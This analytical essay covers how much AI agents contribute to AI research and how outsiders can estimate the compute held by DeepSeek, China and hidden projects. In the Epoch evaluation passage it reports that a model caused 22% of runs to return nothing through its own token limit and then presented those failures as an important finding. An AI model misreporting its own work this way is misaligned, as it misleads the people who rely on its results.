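Even with enough compute for everyone, a million researchers may not be able to work usefully at the same time, because two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Most growth models account for this by raising research effort to a constant power *λ*, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. With a *λ* of 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times as fast.

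Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that a constant penalty is too generous because it implies that a developer could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. However many engineers join a robot factory, for example, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work and combine the results.

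AI research has the same two constraints. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a project needs ten week-long training runs, each designed from the result of the last, it will take ten weeks however many agents work on it. More agents would only let the developer run more such projects at once. Agents also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

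The implications for long-run growth depend on how fast the technology for dividing work improves. If it keeps pace with the number of virtual researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that an explosion in technology remains probable, and that nobody has seriously measured which case applies.

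Trammell himself gives the best reasons to discount the argument. Instances may become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce the need for parallel work. Developers could also train instances to think differently from one another, which would reduce shared errors. Machines need no onboarding, so switching from people to machines could produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

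According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 subagents ran throughout, they worked 192,000 agent-hours, equal to about 90 years of full-time work. However, an operating system is a favourable case for dividing work among agents, because its parts are well understood, tests show whether each one works, and nobody has to wait for a training run. Anthropic also reported the example itself, as part of a product launch.

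Trammell suggests a fairer test, in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many are worth counting as researchers.

### How much research AI does now

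The most direct measure available is Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At the "leads" level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the "collaborates" level, one step below, it does large parts of the work under close direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. None of it was fully autonomous, as Soni also reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

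Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models made the ratings. In a test on freelance projects described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, AI judges gave two models scores about two and a half and three times as high as human evaluators did. Correcting for the same inflation would reduce the 26% to about 10%. The correction may be smaller or unnecessary, though, because classifying who led a piece of work differs from judging its quality.

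Even if the 26% is exact, it doesn't mean AI has replaced a quarter of the researchers or increased output by a quarter. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, work would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

OpenAI found that its researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Research output cannot be growing nearly that fast, so the figure shows how quickly researchers have adopted the tools but is very little evidence of how much each agent contributes to research.

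Outsiders have tested models on whole pieces of work, with less favourable results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, and judged the work as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who relied on the result.

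Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt, and a test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show models failing. Epoch's work also includes graphic design and short articles, which are poor evidence about research at a laboratory.

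A smaller experiment comes closer to that kind of research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged neither result good enough to publish. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Still, the outcome fits the other evidence that instances are much better at carrying out research than at interpreting it.

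Models are improving too fast for any fixed discount to stay valid for long. When the freelance test came out, the best model completed 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### Keeping people, instances and compute separate

Instances clearly do research work, so a count of people alone is now incomplete. But no measurement supports treating an instance as a researcher, and the value of an extra instance depends on how much compute and human attention remain for its experiments. An estimate should therefore list people, instances and compute separately, and show which chips run the instances. For Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, it would look like this:

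| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People | About 5,300 employees, of whom 600–1,300 are researchers |
| Instances doing research | About 30,000 at a time on one platform (August) |
| Total compute | 1.9–2.9 million H100e |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | About 66% of the total, judging by first-half spending |
| Compute running those instances | About 70,000 H100e, already included in the line above |

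Anyone who still wants a single workforce figure has to choose a conversion and state it:

researcher-equivalents = instances × 4.2 × value of an agent-hour relative to a researcher's hour

The factor of 4.2 adjusts for working hours. The last factor should account for speed, work that people reject, and the time they spend reviewing the rest. If an agent-hour is worth between 1% and 50% of a researcher's hour, Anthropic's 30,000 agents are equivalent to between 1,260 and 63,000 researchers. That range is far wider than the uncertainty about Anthropic's staff or chips. It also applies only to work for which the agents have enough compute, so anyone entering the result in a production function as labour should first subtract the 70,000 H100e from the compute available for experiments.

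## Disagreement over what can be known of a developer that discloses little

Anthropic's financial accounts and its reports on its own agents supply most of what an outsider needs to estimate its staff, AI instances and compute. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and a state project might not admit that it exists. Some analysts think this lack of disclosure is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because training large models requires chips, electricity and specialists, which leave traces in sales figures, customs records, satellite images and publications.

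Others think the resulting ranges are too wide to act on. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch AI's data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts its own count, but argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

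### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek gave an unusually exact account of one training run. *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, at an estimated rental cost of $5.58 million, or $2 per chip-hour. The run therefore took about 57 days. An H800 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so DeepSeek had at least 2,048 H100e.

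The cost of the run gives only a lower bound on DeepSeek's compute because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as well as chips used for other work. Scaling it up does not help much. The run used 318 H100e-years of compute. If final runs took a tenth to a fifth of DeepSeek's yearly compute, as they did at the developers Epoch AI examined, its average fleet would have been only 1,600 to 3,200 H100e.

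SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. An H20 has 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, so that fleet is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would have used 1.3% of the fleet's annual computing capacity.

Another figure comes from a transcript leaked in July 2026. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese news service's summary, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company had the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips and was chasing American developers with a twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a twentieth of that is 87,000. Liang may have had an older or smaller rival in mind. He also had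 a reason to stress how few chips he had, since he was asking for money to buy more. In addition, a Chinese developer has little to gain from mentioning any export-controlled chips.

The transcript also mentions 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but estimates eight or ten to one for training large models. The Huawei chips are therefore equivalent to about 10,000 H100e for inference and 4,000 to 5,000 for training.

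Customer traffic offers a check on the number of inference chips. Cunningham estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He thinks 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4 Pro. At those rates, DeepSeek would need 2,800 to 52,000 Huawei chips to serve its paying customers, plus more for its free chat service. The traffic is consistent with the transcript, but also with a fleet several times smaller or larger.

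The best-supported range for mid-2026 is therefore 20,000 to 30,000 H100e, depending on whether the Huawei chips are extra. Both ends rest on one unconfirmed document, although SemiAnalysis's older estimate is similar. Even if the true figure were three times the upper end, DeepSeek would still have had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. An official can use such an estimate to judge whether DeepSeek can match the largest American training runs, but not whether it acquired 10,000 smuggled chips.

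The fleet may soon be much larger. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100e each, they would add about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models and still relies on Nvidia chips for training. Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand of these chips in 2026, so delivery could take more than a year. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* adds that DeepSeek plans about a gigawatt of capacity in the region, far more than these chips need.

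### China's total

Chinese companies get AI chips by importing them legally, buying domestic ones or smuggling. The evidence is different for each.

| Source of chips | H100e by the end of 2025 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia imports | About 400,000 | Nvidia's revenue from China and from chips made for China |
| Domestic production, mostly Huawei | 600,000–800,000 | Analysts' shipment estimates; here, by subtraction |
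| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Reported cases and the size of the black market |
| Total | About 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) | Sum, varying only the smuggling estimate |

Epoch AI estimates China's legal chip imports from Nvidia's reported H20 revenue and its statements about sales to China. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of all A100s before export controls began in 2022. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s but got the compute equivalent of only about 220,000 H100s.

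The range for domestic production comes from Epoch's combined totals for legal and domestic chips, which imply 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The two sources agree if an average Ascend counts as 0.46 to 0.61 H100e, which is plausible for a mix of older and newer models. Epoch's data do not cover Huawei's Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers, including Huawei, delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Huawei's number. If the competitors' chips averaged a fifth of an H100e each, they would add about 170,000 H100e to the total.

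Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, judging by the chips' rated speed. The ranking depends on that measure, which undervalues Nvidia's H20, whose memory is faster than an H100's, and on leaving out smuggled chips, nearly all of which are Nvidia's. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips brings Nvidia to about 1.06 million H100 equivalents and puts it ahead of Huawei.

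Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it counts 282,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted. Half of that comes from one American indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server maker. Another 111,000 H100e is the gap between what Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing chips may never have gone to China.

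Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks becomes known. Epoch's central value for that share is 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages random draws from the two models, which narrows the combined range. The resulting range is probably too narrow, because both models rely on press reports and some of the same chips appear in both.

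The dealer method comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these data patchy and likely unreliable. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

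Trade records are a better check because they do not depend on dealers or journalists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole difference was smuggled chips with the same compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e reached China through Malaysia.

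Including the central estimate for smuggled chips, China had about 9% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. Counting smuggling reconciles Epoch's figure of just over 5%, based on chip sales that leave it out, with its figure of about 10%, based on customs records. The 15% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is less reliable as a national share because it depends on which machines in each country became public.

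All these totals leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They are still good enough to compare China with the largest American companies, since even 2.8 million H100 equivalents is little more than half of what Google alone owned.

Production limits also help to bound the total for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. If world sales add 30 million H100e, Nvidia can account for no more than that, so Huawei would produce less than 1.2 million. Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if smuggling brought in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

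A change in American export policy could matter more than any of this. CFR, an American think tank, considered what would happen if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. The chips would add 3 million H100e, more than all the compute China had at the end of 2025.

### What Horinger shows

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-studied AI site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of IT power. A study Epoch published in November 2026 put the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

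Epoch estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, as it does for American sites, and dated each building from smaller details. In satellite images, coloured streaks on the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning. Building 4 had its cooling towers in March 2026, but there was still a crane over it and no vapour rising. Epoch did not count it as running until an image from May showed moving fans and parked cars. For Building 2, Epoch used the date of a local government notice from September as the completion date and added three months for installing servers.

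The images cannot show how full the buildings are. Epoch assumes that 76% of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger development zone. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

One site can reveal a good deal about a country's technology. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with roughly 1,170 at Colossus 2, so China needs much more electricity for the same rated compute when it uses these Huawei chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later, and Epoch projects that it will have 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

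Horinger is very weak evidence of how much compute China has in total. Its compute is about 4% of the central national estimate for the end of 2025, and nobody can extrapolate from the site to a national total without already knowing its share. China may also have larger sites that nobody outside the country has identified.

### What a hidden project would need

Whether a project can be hidden depends mainly on its size. Berg and Ho's national project, with its training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would need about 22 gigawatts of power, which no government could conceal. But strong models can be trained with far less compute. Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan, another Chinese developer.

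He thinks a whole programme on that scale, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for much of a year. Epoch's projection for Horinger's next building implies about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so the project would use 90 to 180 megawatts, which is comparable to Horinger today. Satellite images would probably reveal such a site, but not whether it was training a secret model or serving ordinary customers.

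Nvidia chips would make concealment much easier. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish K3's final run in about five days. Suppose that a real run took three times as long and that the final run was a fifth of the programme's compute. Spread over a year, the project would need:

50,000 × 5 days × 3 × 5 ÷ 365 days ≈ 10,300 chips

A hidden project with about 26,000 H100 equivalents would draw about 23 megawatts, well within the range of data centres that attract no news coverage. Its chips would amount to about 4% of the central estimate for smuggling, so national totals cannot rule out a project of this size.

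The staff could be just as hard to notice. A project with 300 researchers, roughly as many as DeepSeek has credited on its main papers, would need 2% of the about 15,000 researchers in China who have finished their training. If 8% of those 15,000 leave the field each year, about 1,200 people a year stop publishing for ordinary reasons.

The absence of famous researchers is easier to notice. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample suggests that leading researchers rarely leave the field, so it would be striking if several vanished at once. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

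Epoch's detection rate for smuggling is a rough guide to the chance that someone would notice a hidden project. Its main range is 10 to 80%, although a footnote gives 10 to 60%. If chips, power, staff and leaks each had an independent 25% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. At 10% each, it would be 34%. The true chance is probably lower, because a project that hides its chips well is likely to hide everything else well too. Exposure may also come late. The 2026 Supermicro indictment concerned servers that had reached China by May 2025.

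### Combining weak signs

An analyst who suspects a hidden project will usually have several weak signs and no proof. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each sign

A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the project exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no project. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that a site houses a hidden project, then observes three signs. The percentages are invented for illustration.

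| Sign | Probability if there is a project | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much cooling for the site's declared use | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Several well-known researchers stop publishing | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| A shell company buys thousands of chips | 30% | 10% | 3 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 45, so the odds become 45 to 19, or a probability of 70%. No single sign would have raised the probability above 25%.

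The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent both when the project exists and when it does not. Suppose an ordinary cloud company that hides its purchases from American regulators built the cooling and owns the shell company. The chip purchase then adds almost nothing to the evidence from the cooling, and leaving the purchase out lowers the probability to 44%.

The absence of leaks can also be evidence against the existence of a project. If a real project had a 90% chance of leaking, and a leak would be very unlikely without a project, the absence of leaks would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and lower the probability that the project exists from 70% to 19%. If a real project had only a 25% chance of leaking, the ratio would be about 0.75 and the probability would fall only to 64%. When nobody has photographed a site or interviewed anyone who works there, a lack of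 signs is not evidence, because it would be equally likely with or without a project.

### Which disclosures would help most

Learning what share of chip smuggling goes undetected would most improve estimates of China's total. The assumed detection rate accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the squared error in Epoch's export-side estimate, depending on which of its two ranges is right. Requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers would help, and would also reveal some of the offshore compute that Chinese companies rent.

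Inspections have a mixed record. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspectors arrived. Nvidia inspected one broker's $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled. A cryptographic check of an identity stored inside each chip would be harder to fake than a label, especially if it also confirmed the chip's location.

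Tom's Hardware reports that the United States requires Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A location check would expose any buyer that broke either rule. Chinese regulators also see tracking as a security risk, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and opposes building them in.

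A single developer's IT power at the end of the year and its mix of chips would give outsiders most of what they need to estimate its compute. OpenAI's power figures alone allow an estimate to within a factor of about 1.3. If DeepSeek published the same figures, outsiders would not need to interpret a leaked transcript. But developers fear that such figures would help rivals and weaken their position with suppliers. DeepSeek reportedly paused a funding round after the leak, and Cunningham notes that Liang was said to be frustrated that a confidential discussion had become public. States also worry that a list of sites and their capacity would show an enemy what to attack.

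An independent auditor could answer some of these objections by confirming only that a developer's compute lies within a stated range. This would work for a company like DeepSeek, which has known premises and a product to sell, but it would do little to detect a hidden project, because the auditor would see only the sites the developer chose to declare.
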